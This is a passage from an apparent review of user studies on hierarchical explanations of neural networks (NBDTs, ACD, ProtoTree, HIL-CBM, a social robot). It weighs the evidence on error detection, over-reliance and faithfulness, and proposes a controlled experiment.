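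The choice of level matters to people, though. In a study with 100 participants, explanations from La Rosa and Gilpin's method scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the bird task, while those from a method with a fixed vocabulary, which often gave general answers such as "bird", scored 2.59. The fixed-vocabulary explanations scored higher on whether the concept appeared in the highlighted areas, at 3.83 against 3.32. Neither rating measures how the neuron affects the network's output. The bird network's neurons had an average overlap score of only 0.077 on their strongest activations, and even a perfect score would show where a neuron is active, not whether the classification depends on it. Switching the neuron off and checking which species the network then confuses would test that directly.

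## What people can do with level-by-level explanations

A level-by-level explanation can be useful even if nobody knows whether the network chose the coarse category before the fine one. A developer might use it to catch a mistake, or a doctor to decide whether to follow a recommendation. Researchers have tested several such uses with people, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with another.

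Wan and colleagues ran three surveys on neural-backed decision trees (NBDTs), and Singh and colleagues tested ACD, their tree of words or image patches. Xie and colleagues asked people to rate HIL-CBM, their two-level concept model. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied four kinds of visual explanation, including ProtoTree's paths, with nearly 1,000 participants. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) used a robot that decides in stages whom to address in a group and what kind of remark to make.

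| Study | What it measures | People | Explanation with levels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Spotting the one wrong prediction among three | 600 responses per method | 237 spotted | 87 with saliency maps |
| Wan and colleagues | Following predictions about blurred pictures | 600 responses | 52% agreed with the tree | 28% agreed with the ordinary network |
| Wan and colleagues | Stated trust | 374 people with a preference | 65.9% chose the tree | 34.1% chose saliency maps |
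| Singh and colleagues | Choosing the more accurate of two models | 11 graduate students | Above chance on film reviews and ImageNet | Same scores without the tree: above chance on film reviews only |
| Kim and colleagues | Finding the right class among four | 50 | 33.8% with ProtoTree | 25% by guessing |
| Kim and colleagues | Believing wrong predictions | 50 per method | 62.8% believed with ProtoTree | 53.6% to 67.2% with three methods that have no tree |
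| Xie and colleagues | Rated help in understanding | 50 | 3.39 out of 5 | 2.85 for a flat concept model |
| Nigro and colleagues | Preference between two explanations | 20 | Chosen 45 times out of 80 | Flat version chosen 23 times |
| Nigro and colleagues | Predicting the robot's next decision | 20 | No significant gain | No significant gain from the flat version |

### Spotting a wrong prediction

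Wan and colleagues adopt the definition that a model is interpretable if a person can check its predictions and notice a sizeable mistake. Each question in their first survey showed three pictures and asked respondents to find the one the model had misclassified. Some questions showed the tree's path with its percentages, such as "Animal (90%)" and then "Mammal (95%)", but not the final class. Others showed saliency maps and class probabilities for comparison.

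People gave 237 correct answers out of 600 with the tree and 87 with saliency maps. Guessing among three pictures would give about 200, so the tree's result is only modestly better than chance. The result for saliency maps is far below chance, which suggests that the maps led people to choose the wrong picture. Much of the tree's nearly threefold advantage therefore comes from how badly people did with the maps.

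Wan and colleagues attribute many of the missed errors to the last step being hidden. About 37 percent of the tree's errors happen at that step, for example when it chooses dog instead of cat, so the visible part of the path is correct. If the survey's 600 errors were typical, about 222 were of this kind. People missed 363 errors, so at least 141 of those would have involved a visible wrong turn.

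Kim and colleagues set a harder test, using bird species that most participants could not identify and hiding the class names. When participants judged single predictions with ProtoTree's explanations, they believed 66.0 percent of the right predictions and 62.8 percent of the wrong ones, so the explanations barely helped them tell right from wrong. Participants did better with ProtoPNet, which uses prototypes without a tree, believing 73.2 percent of the right predictions and 53.6 percent of the wrong ones.

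Another version of the test asked participants to identify the first step on ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. They judged 52.8 percent of predictions correctly, not significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Unfamiliarity with decision trees is unlikely to be the reason, because they scored 86.5 percent on questions about a simple one.

In the four-way task, participants made the decisions at the last two nodes of ProtoTree by judging whether each prototype was present in the picture. They scored 33.8 percent, which is what someone would get by judging each node correctly about 58 percent of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34).

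*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hiding how strongly each prototype matched, and not following the model's own process. The last objection applies less to the version that asked people where they first disagreed, because it kept the steps in order. Birdwatchers might also do better than the online workers in the study, and Kim and colleagues say an ideal evaluation would involve such experts.

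The NBDT survey was easier in one respect because someone who sees a truck and reads "Animal" can spot the mistake from everyday knowledge, while ProtoTree's participants had to judge whether two small patches of feathers matched.

### Useful trust or over-reliance

For their second survey, Wan and colleagues blurred CIFAR-10 pictures so heavily that people classified only 27.2 percent correctly on their own. They then showed people the NBDT's prediction with its decision path and the original network's prediction with a saliency map. The two predictions always differed. Each model was right on about 30 percent of the pictures, and both were wrong on the rest. Of the 600 responses, 312 agreed with the NBDT, 167 with the original network and 119 with neither.

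Wan and colleagues point out that 52 percent of responses agreed with the tree although it was right only 30 percent of the time, and they interpret this as improved trust. The same gap could be a warning sign. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. A total of 312 can't show whether they did, because very different behaviour would produce the same total (both splits are invented):

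| | Agreed with the tree when it was right (180 cases) | Agreed when it was wrong (420 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can often tell | 180 | 132 | 312 |
| People who can't tell | 94 | 218 | 312 |

Even in the first row, which is the best case, 22 percent of all responses repeated a wrong answer from the tree. Some of those people might have given the same answer without help; the survey didn't record what they thought before they saw the predictions.

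People do not seem to have followed the models blindly. With both predictions available, they classified 42.5 percent of pictures correctly. They would have scored about 29 percent if their choice to follow a prediction had not depended on whether it was right, and if their independent answers had been as accurate as in the unaided survey. But nobody saw the two predictions without explanations, so the improvement may have come from comparing two suggested answers with a blurry picture. Although the survey is good evidence that paths persuade people, it is weak evidence that paths help them judge which predictions to accept.

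The third survey used pictures on which the tree and the network agreed, and asked people which "expert" they trusted. Among those who chose one over the other, 65.9 percent preferred the tree. On misclassified pictures the share rose to 73.5 percent, which Wan and colleagues again present as favouring the tree. This result is worrying for users, because a good explanation of a wrong answer should make that answer less convincing.

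*Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared people's trust in an AI assistant at the start of each decision with what they then did, leaving out cases where they already agreed with it. Higher trust went with more over-reliance (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78) and less under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). An explanation that raises trust in every prediction equally would therefore probably prevent some mistakes and cause others.

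People also value explanations that don't help them much. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Yet with every explanation method tested, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions they saw.

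### Choosing a model and predicting its behaviour

Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students who had taken a machine learning class to pick the more accurate of two networks from explanations of two predictions. Each network was right about one of the two, so students couldn't just choose the one with the correct answer. The weaker network was a copy of the stronger one with some weights shuffled, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 42.8 to 32.3 percent.

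The comparison included contextual decomposition, which uses nearly the same scores as ACD without building a tree. On film reviews, ACD did significantly better than two other methods but not significantly better than contextual decomposition. On handwritten digits, all methods did about equally well. On ImageNet, only ACD beat guessing, but its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 to 0.15). Each method received only 33 answers per dataset, so even a real difference of 15 points could easily have gone undetected.

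Students also ranked the methods by how much they made them trust the model. ACD clearly ranked highest on film reviews and ImageNet, averaging 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet. But this part of the study used only correct predictions from the stronger network, so it can't show whether ACD would have made students trust a wrong prediction less.

Nigro and colleagues compared two networks that control the same robot. The flat network picks from ten combinations of addressee and remark. The hierarchical network first chooses whether to address one person or the whole group, then whether to start a topic or respond, and then the exact kind of remark. To explain the decisions, they trained decision trees to imitate each network, with a separate tree for each stage of the hierarchical one. GPT-5.4 then turned the paths through the trees into plain text.

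Participants preferred the hierarchical explanations when they saw both kinds side by side, but when they rated each kind separately, their satisfaction did not differ significantly (3.59 against 3.34 out of 5). Neither kind helped them predict what the robot would do next. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too hard, because several responses are often reasonable in a conversation, and that people may have needed more time to learn how the robot behaves.

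In the study by Xie and colleagues, which measured only opinions, 50 people rated explanations for 35 ImageNet pictures. In about half of the ratings, they said HIL-CBM's explanations helped "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with a third for the flat model. They also rated HIL-CBM's explanations as more accurate, at 3.38 against 2.84 for the flat model. Raters could not look inside either network, so they could judge only whether the explanation suited the picture and the label.

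### Why success with users doesn't establish faithfulness

People check an explanation against the picture and their own knowledge, not against the network. A program that classifies a picture first and then looks up a matching path can print the same path as one that classifies by routing the picture through the tree. If both label a terrier as a truck, both print "vehicle", and people will spot the mistake equally well with either.

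Asking students to choose the better model has a similar weakness as a test. Shuffling a network's weights may make its explanations look messier, so students could have picked the model with the tidier explanations whether or not those explanations gave the real reasons for its predictions. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, distinguish descriptive accuracy, meaning how well an explanation captures what a model has learned, from relevance to a particular audience and problem. They present the student experiment as a reality check on ACD, but it tests relevance more directly than descriptive accuracy.

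The robot study shows that people can like an explanation that misdescribes its source. One published example for the flat network includes the reason that the conversation had continued "without becoming repetitive". None of the seven tests on the decision tree's path measures repetition, so the language model apparently added this reason itself. The decision tree was itself only an imitation of the network.

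Predicting a model's behaviour is a more demanding test, because people who can do it must have learned something about the model. But the test can't show the order in which the model makes its choices. Trees A and B from the four-class example give the same answer for every picture, so a person could learn either tree and predict the network perfectly.

### Why a faithful path may not help

By contrast, ProtoTree's path determines its answer when routing is greedy, but people still did little better than guessing. Length is one obstacle. The bird tree in *HIVE* had 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so Kim and colleagues had participants make only the last two decisions in the four-way task. The low score comes from this simplified version.

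The NBDT surveys used a tree for only ten classes. Merging ten classes in pairs gives nine inner nodes, and a path can average as few as 3.4 choices. Doing the same with ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives 999 inner nodes and an average path of at least about ten choices. Many of those nodes would have no WordNet name, so the survey results may not carry over to larger trees.

More detail can also add little. In *Clarity* (2026), people judged from a model's concepts alone whether it was right. One picture of chaparral, a dry shrubland, had 13 true concepts. One model selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, 11 of them correct. The longer list gives a reader 34 more concepts to read but only one more correct one.

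A path is also hard to use if people's understanding of its steps doesn't match what the network computes. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between ProtoTree's similarity scores and people's ratings of the same patches. NBDTs use words instead of patches, but some of their groups, such as one containing frogs, cats and airplanes, have no natural name.

Showing the levels one at a time might help users. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that people understood models better when explanations balanced coarse and fine detail, and that they can benefit from seeing a simple version first. A program could display "animal" and let the user open the next level. The survey's findings concern the amount of detail in explanations in general, so this remains to be tested on decision paths.

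### The same explanation with and without its levels

Most of these experiments can't show that the levels themselves made the difference. Wan and colleagues compared a path in words with a map of pixels, and Xie and colleagues compared two models with different concepts and accuracies. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), which tested a system that infers people's goals from their computer use, has the same limitation. Of its 14 participants, 13 found a hierarchical trace transparent enough, compared with 6 for raw screenshots. But the trace also interpreted the screenshots, which a flat list could have done too. Two participants preferred the screenshots, partly for their simplicity.

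The robot study comes closer, but its two explanations came from different networks. Both explanations also used the same two headings, one for whom to address and one for what to say, so readers could not see most of the hierarchy. ACD and contextual decomposition are the closest match because they share a scoring method. But ACD's tree adds scores for groups of words or patches, so students who saw it had more information as well as more structure.

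A direct test would use one network and the same pictures for three groups of people:

1. One group sees the final class and its probability.
2. Another also sees the full path, with its names and percentages in order.
3. The last group sees everything that the second group sees, but with the steps shuffled into a flat list.

The researchers would then count how often each group accepts correct predictions and wrong ones. If the path and the shuffled list work equally well, the benefit comes from the additional names and percentages, not from their order from coarse to fine.
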